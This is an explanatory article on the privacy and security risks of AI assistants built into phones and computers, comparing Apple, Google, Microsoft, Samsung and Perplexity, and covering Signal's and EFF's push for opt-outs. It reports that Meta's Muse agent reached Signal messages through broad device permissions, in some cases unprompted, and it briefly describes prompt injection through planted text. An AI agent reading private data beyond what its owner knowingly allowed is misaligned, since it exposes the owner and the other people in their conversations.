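# AI assistants built into phones and computers: the security risks of their access to personal data

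## What a built-in assistant can see and do on a device

A built-in assistant is an AI assistant that ships with a phone or computer's operating system, or with one manufacturer's version of it, and has access that ordinary apps do not get. Older built-in assistants mostly set timers and looked things up. Assistants in late 2026 can read what is on the screen, search the owner's messages and mail, and carry out tasks in other companies' apps. To do this, they need access to personal data that phone systems had long kept separate. The companies that control those systems (the platform makers) now disagree with messaging apps, privacy groups, competition regulators and some governments about how much access assistants should have.

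Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June for iOS 27 and its other systems. The assistant finds things in the owner's messages, mail and photos, answers questions about the screen and takes actions in apps. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that in early November it ran in six languages on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, and that Apple did not offer it on iPhones in the European Union or mainland China. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes Gemini Intelligence as a group of Android features that fill in forms, suggest information the owner seems to need and operate apps on request. Windows Recall takes periodic pictures of the screen that the owner can search later, but Microsoft requires the owner to opt in before it saves any. Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, comes with Windows 11 and can look at a window the user shares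 with it. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, first released its Doubao phone assistant in December 2025 as a preview on a ZTE handset. Doubao operates other companies' apps by reading the screen and imitating taps.

### Sandboxes, permissions and encryption

Each app on a phone runs in an app sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data. A game, for example, cannot open a banking app's files. Android isolates apps by giving each its own user identity, as if each were a different person with an account on a shared computer, and iOS confines each app to its own area of storage. To use things outside the sandbox, such as the microphone, camera, contact list or location, an app needs permission. The system usually asks the owner to grant it when the app first tries to use them.

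Computers restrict programs less than phones do. A conventional Windows program can read most of its user's files, and Recall takes its pictures with the same screenshot functions that any screen-recording program uses. macOS is stricter than Windows but less strict than phones, and it asks the owner before a program may record the screen or control other programs.

End-to-end encryption protects against a different danger, the interception of messages in transit. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the devices of the people in the conversation can unscramble it. The messaging company's servers pass the message on without being able to read it. Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit, encrypts all its conversations this way, and so do WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage.

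The recipient still has to read the message, so the operating system must draw it on the display as ordinary text, which any part of the operating system can then access. An assistant that reads the screen therefore does not need to break the encryption, as the anoni.net community points out in *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). The sandbox does not prevent this, because it separates apps from each other and is enforced by the operating system itself. The operating system could always have read everyone's messages, but it now includes a component designed to read and interpret them and sometimes send them to a server.

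### How the assistant gets data

The most disputed way for an assistant to get information is by reading the screen, which Apple calls Onscreen Awareness and Google calls screen context. Antonio Cancio, an Apple engineer, told developers in 2026 that when a person starts a Siri request, Siri can by default read the text on the screen, but only "what's in the pixels". It could read the track names in a music app, for example, but not play the tracks. If a developer tags the items on screen, such as each message in a chat, with identifiers that Siri can look up, Siri can also answer detailed questions about those items and act on them. In a list, it can even find items that the user has selected and scrolled out of view.

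Elsewhere Apple tells developers that the system cannot directly use the data in an app's interface, because that data is private to the app until the developer tags it. The two accounts are consistent only if "data" means the structured content behind the display. The system can read plain visible text whether or not the developer has tagged it.

Products also differ in when they read the screen. Siri reads it when the owner makes a request. Gemini's screen context reads it automatically and has separate switches for taking the text and taking a screenshot. Once switched on, Recall saves a new picture whenever the screen has changed, without a request. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) describes this as happening every few seconds in practice. Recall leaves out private browsing in supported browsers, and by default it tries to detect and skip screens with sensitive information.

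A message preview in a notification passes part of a conversation from the messaging app to the operating system. On Android, Gemini can read notifications once the owner turns on a setting called Device Assistance. *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, suspects most people have the setting on because basic functions such as timers need it. On Apple devices, a developer can link a notification to its message, and when Siri reads the notification aloud through the owner's earphones, the owner can dictate a reply.

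The device also keeps an index, a searchable store of content from many apps. Apple's is the Spotlight index, and Android's central store is AppSearch. Developers at other companies choose whether to add their apps' content. For some types of app, Apple's index can match by meaning as well as by exact words, so a request for "the place Sam recommended" might find a message that contains neither "place" nor "recommended". Cancio told developers to delete index entries when people remove the content from the app. If a developer forgets, the index still holds something the owner believes is gone.

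Apps can also report the owner's actions to the system. When the owner sends a message by hand, the messaging app may "donate" a record of it. The system keeps these records in a temporary transcript and uses them to guess, for example, which app the owner prefers for each contact. Siri's suggestions also draw on browsing history, emails, messages, images, notifications and contacts, which the phone processes locally, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*.

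Finally, an assistant can get data from the device's sensors. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which sets out how Google's assistant connects to Android, uses the term "ambient data" for the continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. With this stream, an assistant can recognise a sound or an object in front of the camera, or guide someone through what is on the display. The microphone also has to listen for a wake phrase such as "Hey Google", even when the display is off.

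### How it acts

The tidier method uses structured app actions, which are tasks, such as "send a message", that an app's developer has chosen to offer to assistants. Android provides these through App Functions and Apple through App Intents. A language model interprets the user's request, picks an available action and fills in the details, and the app then runs its own code to carry it out. Developers have to fit an action to one of Apple's predefined templates to connect it to Siri AI.

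In Apple's June 2026 demonstration, Siri both read a user's data and acted on it. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a presenter asking Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, searched the user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation with the recipe and prepared it to send to a group chat. A layer that Apple calls the System Orchestrator coordinated the index, the information on screen and the actions that apps had offered.

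Siri can ask for confirmation before an action with real consequences. By default, it treats an item as private to the owner and may skip the confirmation. The developer has to flag items shared with other people, such as a calendar event with guests, so this safeguard depends partly on the developer doing so.

In screen automation, an assistant operates an app by imitating a person's taps and typing. Android's version, Computer Control, opens the app in a separate virtual window and works in the background while the owner does something else. In the Commission's example, an assistant opens a shopping list, reads it, and then opens a supermarket's app to order each item. Because the assistant uses the same buttons a person would, the supermarket does not need to build an "order groceries" action for it. Gemini could already order food and book rides this way by November 2026, according to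 *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (Keverenge, 2026). Google says Gemini starts such a task only on the owner's command and can reach only the apps the owner allows.

Assistants can also change system settings: brightness, Bluetooth, do-not-disturb, whatever is playing. This is the least sensitive of the three.

### What a downloaded app can get

An app that the owner installs from a store gets little of this access through official channels. The Commission says many key Android features are available almost exclusively to Gemini, and in July 2026 it ordered Google to open eleven of them to competitors. At Apple's 2026 conference, a developer said there was no interface for an app to direct other apps and asked whether an app could do so by itself. An Apple engineer did not dispute that the interface was missing, and said that content apps add to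 the index is available "to the system alone".

| Route | Android name | Apple name | What a downloaded phone app can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reading | Screen context | Onscreen Awareness | Android: yes, through an accessibility service. iPhone: only a recording the owner starts |
| Notifications | Device Assistance | Siri announcements | Android: yes, if the owner grants notification access. iPhone: only its own |
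| On-device index | AppSearch | Spotlight index | It can add its own content but has no central access to everyone else's |
| Microphone and camera | Ambient data | Siri, Visual Intelligence | Yes, with permission, though without the built-in assistant's always-on wake phrase |
| Structured app actions | App Functions | App Intents | It can offer actions but not direct those of other apps |
| Screen automation | Computer Control | None announced for Siri AI | Android: taps through an accessibility service. iPhone: no |

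The main exception is the accessibility service. Android and macOS have interfaces for software that helps disabled people use a device, such as screen readers, which speak the display aloud for people who cannot see it. A screen reader has to read the text in every app, and software for people who cannot use a touchscreen has to be able to press every button. An agent with the same permission can do the same things, so it comes close to matching a built-in assistant's screen reading and screen automation, though it still lacks the index and the structured actions.

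Muse, an AI agent from Meta, is the best-documented case. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 as a download for iPhone and Android, and it runs in a private virtual machine, according to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026). The virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, isolates each user's agent from other users' agents but does not affect what the agent may collect from the phone.

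*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her, unprompted, to answer her sister's message on Signal. She did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications. Reuters then tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it used notifications on an Android phone and the accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop. An iPhone blocked the same requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), which adds that Apple has since restricted access through the accessibility tools on Macs.

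Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The tests are good evidence of what Muse can reach, but weaker evidence of how often it reads messages without being asked, because the testers asked it to read them. The reports of unprompted reading come from employees' posts. Even so, the tests make it hard to treat the sandbox as the main protection on a device whose owner approved a few broad permissions during setup.

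### One message, followed through the phone

Suppose an iPhone owner who has Siri AI switched on gets a message from a friend in an encrypted chat: "Biopsy moved to Thursday the 14th at 9, can you drive me?" With the chat open, the owner asks Siri to add the appointment to the calendar.

Before the owner asks the assistant anything, the text is already in at least two places, the friend's messaging app and the owner's. The messaging company's server has handled only the scrambled version. If the owner allows message previews on the lock screen, there may be another copy in the database where iOS keeps notifications. In a criminal case that came to light in 2026, which involved no assistant, the FBI recovered Signal messages from that database even though the defendant had deleted Signal and set the messages to disappear. The lock-screen previews had left the text behind, according to MacRumors'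 *iOS 26.4.2 Patches Flaw That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*, and Apple has since changed how iOS handles that text.

When the owner asks, Siri reads the text off the screen. This example assumes a messaging app that allows such capture. Signal's iPhone app has blocked it by default since November 2026, so the attempt would normally fail there. Siri may handle the request on the phone or send it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, and the screen does not show which. Apple says these servers don't store the data or make it accessible to the company. In its privacy notice, Apple explains where "your request" goes but doesn't specify whether text captured from the screen goes too. Presumably it does when a server has to work out the date, since the date is in the text.

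Siri then calls the calendar app's action for a new event, perhaps without asking for confirmation. The calendar app stores the entry, something like "Drive Ana to biopsy, 9am", and Spotlight probably indexes it. The entry also goes to whichever company hosts the calendar. Apple does not end-to-end encrypt iCloud calendars, and an employer may be able to read a work calendar. The calendar entry is therefore likely to be the most exposed copy in the chain, though it would be just as exposed if the owner had typed it in.

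The assistant leaves some traces that typing would not. The phone stores a history of Siri interactions, and conversations saved in the Siri app sync to the owner's other devices with end-to-end encryption. Apple keeps a record of each request's category and whether it succeeded for up to two years, under a random identifier that it does not tie to the owner's account. If the owner has opted in to help improve Siri, Apple also collects the text of what the owner said and the conversation history from the Siri app.

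Other systems would store different copies of the message. On Android, Gemini could take it as text or as a screenshot. On a Windows computer with Recall switched on and a chat program that did not block it, Recall would store a picture of the conversation before the owner had asked for anything, and the picture would outlast a message set to disappear. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026), Signal's president, complains that once an assistant has captured the text, it sits in whatever database or server the assistant uses, and Signal can do nothing more about it. She also reports that the documentation is so thin that her developers spent months on forensic work to find out how these assistants obtain app data. Any outsider's account of where the copies are kept, including this one, is therefore likely to miss some.

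### Who might want the copies

The risk from this access depends on whom the owner is worried about. The assistant's vendor doesn't need to break in, because it wrote the software and often runs the servers. It might want the data to improve its products, train models or sell advertising. Apple, for example, says it stores search requests made through Siri and uses them to improve Search, but promises not to build marketing profiles from Siri data. Some mix of law, reputation and technical limits on its own servers restrains a vendor.

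An outside attacker, such as a fraudster or a spy with no power over the vendor, wants passwords, money or the contents of particular conversations. The assistant is an attractive target because it can already read private data and take actions. The attacker may not need to get past the sandbox if the assistant treats text in a planted email or web page as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

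A state may want one suspect's messages or the habits of a whole population. It can compel a vendor within its reach to hand over data or change its software, so copies on servers are convenient for it to obtain. It can also seize the phone, as happened in the FBI case, which gives it the same access as a thief, a border officer or an abusive partner who knows the passcode. Anyone holding the device wants the data stored on it, including notification records, the index, the assistant's history and Recall's pictures. Microsoft encrypts those pictures and requires a fingerprint or face to view them, which should stop a casual thief but may not stop someone who can force the owner to unlock the machine. Storing everything on the device instead of in the cloud does not protect it from people who have the device, and may leave them more to find.

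## The platform makers' case for deep integration

Platform makers argue that an assistant is of little use unless it knows what its owner is doing. At a briefing on the Galaxy S26 in February 2026, Samsung executives gave reporters the example of telling the phone "call me a ride back to my hotel", according to The Gadgeteer's *Why Samsung's AI Phone Still Asks for Permission*. To do this, the phone has to know where the owner is and which hotel they are staying at, then open Uber with the trip filled in. An assistant that could see only its own app would have to ask for the address, which might take the owner as much effort as opening Uber themselves. Apple (2026) made a similar case for Siri AI in June, saying that its "personal context understanding" lets it find things in messages, mail and photos.

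The platform makers think that if some software has to have this access, it should come from the company that already secures the device. An iPhone owner relies on Apple to isolate apps, encrypt storage and fix flaws. The operating system could read everything on the phone before Siri AI existed, so a built-in assistant does not obviously add another company for the owner to trust, whereas a downloaded agent does. Meta's Muse reached Signal messages through permissions that Google and Apple had designed for other purposes. A platform maker can instead build narrower forms of access, such as structured app actions, and have the operating system enforce their limits. Apple complained in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that regulators had rejected all its proposals for safely supporting other assistants alongside its own.

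This is a good argument about who could read the data, but an assistant also changes how much of it the company's software actually reads and how much leaves the phone. The list of companies is also sometimes longer than the argument implies. Apple refined its largest cloud model from Google's Gemini models, and Sullivan cites a report that some of Siri's processing might run in Google's data centres.

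A platform maker can also change an assistant after selling the phone. If researchers find a flaw, one update can fix it on millions of devices, and the company can cut off an app or partner that misbehaves. Apple did something like this when it restricted the Mac accessibility tools after the Reuters tests of Muse, and when it changed how iOS handles the notification text that the FBI had recovered. But an update can just as easily widen an assistant's access, and the owner has little say in either case beyond the settings the company provides.

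Microsoft's Recall feature provides evidence for and against deep integration. Microsoft argues that people forget where they saw something, and a searchable record of the screen lets them find it by description. When it announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to switch the feature on by default. Outside security researchers then showed that other programs could read Recall's database. Microsoft delayed the release, made Recall opt-in and added the current encryption and identity check. As the company that secured the device, Microsoft was able to fix the design, but it had also approved the flawed one.

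### Google's three principles for Gemini Intelligence

Google groups its safeguards under "explicit user control", "comprehensive data protection" and "operational transparency".

Under the principle of user control, owners can switch off whole AI features or parts of them. Gemini can fill in forms from personal data only if the owner has connected it to Android's autofill service, and the owner can disconnect it later. Google says it designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before making a purchase, but it makes no similar commitment about other actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message to the wrong person. When Google published the principles, it had not finished the controls over which apps Gemini may operate. It promised settings to turn on automation for specific apps "later this year", and until then owners were presumably to give permission through prompts.

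Consent works differently for Magic Cue, which suggests information the owner may need, such as a flight number during a call to an airline. Google counts a tap on a suggestion as the owner's decision to share the data. But Magic Cue has already read personal data to produce the suggestion, so an owner who objects to that has to turn the feature off in settings.

Google's main answer to that objection is data protection. It says it processes the ambient data behind features like Magic Cue using Private Compute Core (an isolated part of Android), protected KVM (which can run software in a virtual machine that the rest of the phone cannot read) or Private AI Compute (its cloud system for sensitive requests). Many other Gemini Intelligence features use the same infrastructure as Google's existing products. That infrastructure may protect data very well from outsiders, but Google does not say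 that it keeps the data from Google. An owner could easily read the announcement as promising the stronger protection for every feature. Google also says it is building safeguards against prompt injection for tasks in which Gemini acts on the owner's behalf.

Google's transparency measures let the owner see when some AI features are active. While Gemini is operating an app, the owner can select "View progress" to watch it work. If the owner does something else in the meantime, a notification that cannot be dismissed stays at the top of the screen. Rambler, which turns speech into text, shows when it is on. Google describes no similar live signal for when Magic Cue is working in the background.

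Google also said that Android's Privacy Dashboard, which already shows which apps have used things like the microphone, would "soon" show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. As described, this log would show that Gemini had opened a messaging app but not which conversation it had read, and activity more than a day old would not appear.

### Siri AI's controls at launch

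Apple (2026) released Siri AI on 14 September with iOS 27. The company still called it a beta and limited daily use, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026).

The main control is that the owner has to enable Siri AI. If the owner does not, Apple says Siri handles requests on the device "whenever possible" and sends none to Private Cloud Compute, though it may still send searches to Apple's other servers. Owners who enable Siri AI can exclude individual apps, stop Siri from using their location and stop its personalisation from syncing between devices. Parents can block Siri altogether through Screen Time. Owners must opt in separately to send requests or images to ChatGPT, and Apple hides the phone's internet address from OpenAI when they do.

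The defaults for data collection are less consistent. Apple keeps recordings only if the owner opts in, but it stores search queries unless the owner turns off a setting called Help Apple Improve Search.

To help Siri understand requests, the phone may also send Apple background information, including contacts' names and relationships ("my dad"), the names given to people in Photos and the names of installed apps. Apple says it does not tie this information to the owner's account or sell it, but a list of relatives' names could by itself identify someone.

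Siri's settings show whether the device processes speech itself or sends it to Apple. If the owner turns off both Siri and Dictation, the phone deletes the stored transcripts of past requests. However, when Siri does something in another company's app, Apple's controls don't cover the data Siri passes on, and that company's privacy policy applies instead.

Apple describes fewer ways than Google to watch the assistant at work, probably in part because Siri AI acts through structured app actions, so there are no taps to watch. A list of what Siri read to answer each request would still be useful.

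### Samsung and Perplexity

Samsung has gone further by giving another company deep access. In this vetted-partner model, the platform maker chooses an outside firm, agrees terms with it and lets its assistant do things an ordinary downloaded app cannot. *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026) announced on 22 February that the AI search company Perplexity would have an agent on Samsung's next flagship phones. Owners would call it by saying "Hey Plex" or holding the side button. The agent would be "deeply embedded" in Samsung's Notes, Clock, Gallery, Reminder and Calendar apps, and would also work with some apps from other companies.

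Samsung presented this as giving users a choice. It cited internal research in which nearly eight in ten users relied on more than two types of AI agent, and said that working at the system level let it "curate" outside services so that they felt like part of the phone. Five days later, Perplexity (2026) went further in a social media post, calling its product "a system-level AI". It said Samsung had never before given "OS-level access" to any app other than its own or Google's. Bixby, Samsung's own assistant, would also use Perplexity for complex and web-based questions, across 800 million devices in 2026.

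John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, objected that this breaks the sandbox model. The sandbox limits the damage when one app has a flaw or its maker behaves badly. If an agent can work across notes, photos and the calendar, a flaw in the agent exposes all of them, and the device's owner now depends on the security of two companies.

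Samsung came closest to an answer in a footnote to an Australian version of the announcement on 2 March, where it said that owners could remove the Perplexity app at any time and had to grant permissions before it could work with other apps. In the same version, Samsung replaced "deeply embedded" with wording about working with "compatible" apps. On a US support page, it also describes separate switches for letting the assistant analyse text and images on the screen.

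That answers part of the objection. If the agent has to ask for each permission, the sandbox still restricts it except where the owner has approved access. But people approve permissions during setup without much thought, as the Muse case suggests, and permission to read a calendar does not control what Perplexity does with the entries afterwards. Removing the app would presumably not stop Bixby from sending questions to Perplexity either.

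It soon became harder to tell how much access Perplexity had. Some early buyers reported that "Hey Plex" disappeared after a software update, and one found that the app had not come preinstalled, according to Android Authority's *'Hey Plex' mysteriously disappears from Galaxy S26 series* (2026). Samsung took down its original announcement, then described the change as "ongoing product refinement" affecting only the wake phrase and "cross-app actions across select Samsung apps". These two features most clearly set Perplexity apart from an ordinary download. By June, Samsung (2026) was telling owners on a UK support page to download Perplexity, log in and choose it as their default assistant. The wake phrase was back as "Hey, Perplexity" and worked with the screen off, and the agent could carry out commands in Samsung's apps, such as setting an alarm.

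If the update did remove the wake phrase, the episode supports the claim that a platform maker can withdraw a partner's access on phones it has already sold. It is less reassuring about the vetting of partners, because Samsung's executives told reporters in February that they were working with partners such as Perplexity on similar privacy standards, but that those conversations were still evolving. Samsung had already announced the integration by then, although the terms that a partner's safety depends on seem to have been unfinished.

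### Which safeguards outsiders can check

Some of these safeguards are limits that software enforces, while others are promises about how a company will behave.

| Safeguard | What enforces it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI sends nothing to Private Cloud Compute until the owner enables it | A system setting | Whether the phone contacts those servers with the setting off |
| Gemini automates only the apps the owner allows | Android, as Google describes it | Whether testers can get it into other apps |
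| Gemini asks before a purchase | The assistant's design | Testers can find failures but cannot rule them out |
| A notification stays up while Gemini operates an app | Android | Anyone can see it |
| Apple builds no marketing profile from Siri data | A promise | Very little without access to Apple's records |
| Samsung does not keep data from cloud-based Galaxy AI features | A promise | Very little without access to Samsung's servers |
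| Perplexity needs permission to use Samsung's apps | Android's permissions | What the owner has granted, but not what Perplexity does with the data |

The settings are easier to test than the promises, but monitoring a phone's network traffic usually shows only that the phone contacted a server and roughly how much data it sent, because the content is encrypted. The platform maker also writes the software that enforces the settings, so a test of one version may not hold for the next. Google says it publishes key parts of its AI security code, pays for outside audits and uses binary transparency, a public record that lets researchers check whether a phone is running the same software as other phones. These measures are better than a written promise, but Google decides which parts of the code are "key".

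Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing specifications "at least facilitates external validation". Apple invites researchers to inspect Private Cloud Compute. Sullivan found that, as of June, Apple had not opened the part that depends on Google to the same inspection, so outsiders largely had to trust Apple's claims about it.

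Samsung asks users to trust its promises more than Apple or Google does. Its Photo Editor tells owners that it will send their image to servers but that Samsung will not store it. Siddiqui (2026), in *Samsung is working on a private cloud for Galaxy AI*, reported in late November that a test version of Samsung's software contained code for a stronger safeguard. Before sending a request, the phone would apparently check that Samsung's server was running genuine software, and Samsung would list that software in a record it could not change unnoticed. The code also includes a mode that skips some of the checks, possibly for internal testing, and Samsung has not announced the system. For now, Galaxy owners who do not want to rely on Samsung's promise can turn on "Process data only on device", which switches off the cloud-based features, including writing help and generative photo edits.

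## The case that apps and their users must be able to refuse

Platform makers decide how much access their assistants have to other companies' apps, and give device owners settings to limit that access. Signal and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) think an app, or the person using it, should be able to block the assistant's access to the app completely.

Whittaker writes that Signal has backed its promise of privacy for over a decade with open-source code, which anyone can inspect, and an encryption protocol that experts have checked by formal proof. Signal controls both, but neither protects a copy that the operating system makes of what is on the screen. Signal can therefore promise privacy only if Apple, Google or Microsoft keeps that copy safe. Whittaker calls this "an existential threat to Signal".

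One objection is that Whittaker argues from what the assistants can capture, not from a known leak. Meta's employees did catch an assistant reading Signal messages, but it was Muse, which device owners download, not Siri or Gemini. I don't think her argument needs a leak, because a guarantee is weaker if it depends on another company's conduct, even if that company behaves well.

Apps can already refuse some kinds of access. A developer can keep messages out of the on-device index and offer no structured app actions. Signal, for example, does not support the feature that connects apps to Gemini. It is harder for a developer to withhold the text that an app has to show on the screen and, unless the user hides it, in notifications.

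### Blocking screenshots

Signal first dealt with this problem in May 2025, when it turned on a setting called Screen security by default in its Windows 11 app to keep messages out of Microsoft's Recall. The setting uses a flag that Windows provides to protect copyrighted material such as films. Windows still shows a flagged window on the monitor but leaves its contents out of screenshots and recordings, including Recall's.

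Signal presented this as a workaround and warned that some screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly with the setting on. Microsoft had given browsers a better option. Recall skips private browsing windows in supported browsers, but users can still take screenshots of them. Eighteen months later, Signal was still asking Microsoft for a proper way to opt out.

On 20 November 2026, Signal announced similar measures for phones. On iOS 27, it now blocks screenshots by default, both inside the app and in the App Switcher, which shows thumbnails of recently used apps. If an app has not tagged its content, Siri can read only the app's pixels, so blocking screenshots should leave Siri with nothing to read. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, tried to take a screenshot in the app and got Signal's logo on a white background. The setting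 is called "Block Siri AI", but it also blocks the user's own screenshots. Users can turn it off in Signal's privacy settings.

On Android, Signal allows screenshots until it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. It then turns on Screen security, which blocks screenshots in the app until the user turns the setting off. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* says Signal treats Android differently because, on many phones other than Google's Pixel, it cannot reliably detect attempts to take a screenshot once it has disabled screenshots. The screenshot would fail without explanation, and the user would probably think the phone was broken.

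When the Android protection comes on, a prompt offers to turn it back off. Signal's source code shows that the prompt then does not reappear for 90 days, so someone who turns the protection off in a hurry could go that long without a reminder. The protection also works only on versions of Android where Signal can detect the assistant. Anyone who doesn't want to rely on detection can turn on Screen security in advance. Among Apple's and Google's systems, Signal blocks screenshots by default only on iOS 27, although *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as doing so on both companies' systems.

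Signal has no equivalent protection on Macs. It says it has found no programming interface that reliably blocks screenshots there. macOS lets an app block continuous screen recording, but most agents read apps by taking single screenshots. Signal advises Mac users to block Siri's access through Apple's settings.

On iOS 27, Signal's protection against the assistant's screenshots also blocks the user's own. People take screenshots of chats to save an address, show a friend a joke or keep evidence of a threat. To do so, a Signal user has to turn off the protection, take the screenshot and remember to turn the protection back on. Signal cannot block only the assistant, because the operating system provides one switch for both. The operating system also enforces that switch, so Signal's defence against the platform maker's software still depends on the platform maker honouring it.

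### Routes that stay open

Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An agent might, for example, retrieve messages from files stored on the device. The app sandbox should prevent a downloaded phone app from doing this, but it does not restrict the operating system. In *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) reports that Signal also regards accessibility functions as a possible weak point.

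*Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (Starks, 2026) and other news reports linked the announcement to Muse. But the new measures would probably not have changed the results of the Reuters tests that Paul reported, because a screenshot block does not cover notifications, Signal has no block on Macs, and the iPhone refused Muse's requests anyway. Signal aimed the measures at assistants built into phones, so this does not mean they fail at their purpose. A Signal user worried about Muse can check the permissions they have given it and set Signal to hide message text in notifications, which removes the text that Muse read on Android.

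The block also protects only the device it runs on. Reuter gives the example of an uncle who exposes everyone else in the family's encrypted group chat by having his assistant summarise it. Signal therefore has a good reason to switch the protection on by default, because careful users benefit when careless ones leave it on. But the default doesn't help if the uncle turns the protection off or reads the chat on a Mac.

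### What Signal wants instead

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access. The opt-out would cover screen reading, files, notifications and programming interfaces, and it should not break the app's basic functions. Signal could then refuse Siri access to its app and still let people take screenshots.

It also wants technical documentation of how the assistants get and process data. This seems to me the easier demand to meet, because documentation would take no feature away from anyone. Without it, developers at other companies presumably have to repeat Signal's months of forensic work or go without the information. Whittaker adds that confidential computing, which aims to hide data even from the company running the server, is only a partial answer, because the platform makers would still decide how much privacy to guarantee.

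The opt-out is harder because it moves a decision from the phone's owner to the app's developer. Signal lets users override its current block, but an opt-out built into the operating system might not. The digital rights campaign *AI SNITCHES*, from Fight for the Future, calls for a signal that developers can use to block agents and that users cannot override. It also calls for a single control that shuts agents out of the whole device, and for any participant in a private conversation to be able to ban agents from it. That ban would be on by default for direct messages.

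A block that nobody can override seems too strong as a general rule. A messaging app might use it to protect the people in a conversation, but a shop could use it to stop an assistant from comparing its prices with a competitor's. For private messages, a default block that the user can lift would meet most of Signal's needs. The other people in the chat would still have to rely on that user's judgement.

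### EFF's campaign and the Excluded Apps setting

EFF puts more weight on the user's choice than on the developer's. Its 2026 campaign, Encrypt It Already, mostly asks companies for more encryption, such as end-to-end encryption by default for WhatsApp backups and Ring cameras. But it also asks Apple and Google to let users block AI from individual secure chat apps. CyberInsider's *encrypt it already campaign demands strong e2ee across popular platforms* compares this to existing permissions for location and the microphone. EFF accepts that users would lose some features, and it asks for a setting that is easy to understand, which it says the current controls are not.

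Apple's controls got more confusing before they improved. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide for EFF, Klosowski (2026) explains that enabling Siri AI merges Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool, so pulling down on the screen to find an app now also calls up the assistant. At launch in September, keeping Siri AI away from one app meant changing several settings, and none of them stopped it from reading that app's screen. The only way to prevent that was to turn Siri AI off.

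Will Dormann, a security researcher, also had trouble with the settings. The day after the release, he posted that iOS 27 had no main switch for Apple Intelligence, Apple's wider set of AI features, and that the update had turned those features back on for people who had disabled them (Dormann, 2026). To turn off the writing tools, he had to go into Screen Time, which most people know as parental controls. There he found a choice between Siri AI and "Siri Classic", but couldn't work out whether the old Siri on its default settings involved less AI than the new one with everything restricted. This is one person's post, but if a security researcher can't tell what the switches do, most owners probably can't either.

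Apple added Excluded Apps in iOS 27.2, whose release notes are dated 26 October. The owner opens Siri in Settings, taps Excluded Apps and picks the apps that Siri, Search and suggestions may not read. In *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026), EFF said this fulfilled one of the campaign's requests. Apple put the same setting in macOS 27, and Signal recommends it to Mac users.

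Excluding an app stops Siri from using its content and from reading it on screen. If the owner excludes Signal, Siri can't pick out a date from a Signal chat. Excluding Apple's own Messages app stops Siri from reading messages aloud or replying to them. The app's content may also disappear from the phone's search results and suggestions, although this isn't explicit in Apple's notes.

*The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* reports that EFF treats the lost features as a sign that the setting works. The lost features are good evidence that Siri no longer uses the app's data in its answers, but weaker evidence that no part of the system still collects that data. An outsider would need Apple's documentation or a technical test to establish that the collection has stopped.

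Excluded Apps strengthens Signal's case in one respect, because Apple's software can apparently block Siri from reading an app's screen without stopping the owner from taking screenshots. Apple has given that control to owners but not to developers.

The owner also has to know that the Excluded Apps setting exists. On 1 December, Evans (2026) was still introducing it to Engadget's readers in *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*, suggesting it for work emails and plans for surprise parties. The update that added the setting also expanded what Siri AI could read to include photos attached to messages, voicemails, Safari history and the names of people invited to calendar events. An owner who installed the update and changed nothing therefore gave the assistant access to more data than before. That falls short of EFF's principle that an assistant built into the system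 should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. A person who switches on Siri AI for help with their calendar hasn't obviously agreed to have their Signal chats read, though Apple could reply that switching it on is opting in.

### The same controls on Android

Android has a better default for the content stored in apps. Gemini can use an app's content through its Connected Apps list only if the owner connects the app, whereas Siri AI can use whatever an app has made available unless the owner excludes that app. EFF likes the opt-in but thinks the menus are not very intuitive. Signal is not on the Connected Apps list, so Gemini cannot read Signal's content this way.

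Users can turn off Gemini's automatic screen reading only for all apps at once. With it off, they can still ask Gemini about a particular screen. Notification reading also has a single switch for all apps, called Device Assistance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants Google to let users turn off both screen reading and notification reading for individual apps.

| What the owner wants to keep from the assistant | iPhone with iOS 27.2 | Android with Gemini |
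|---|---|---|
| One app's stored content | Add the app to Excluded Apps | Leave the app unconnected |
| One app's screen | Add the app to Excluded Apps | No setting for a single app |
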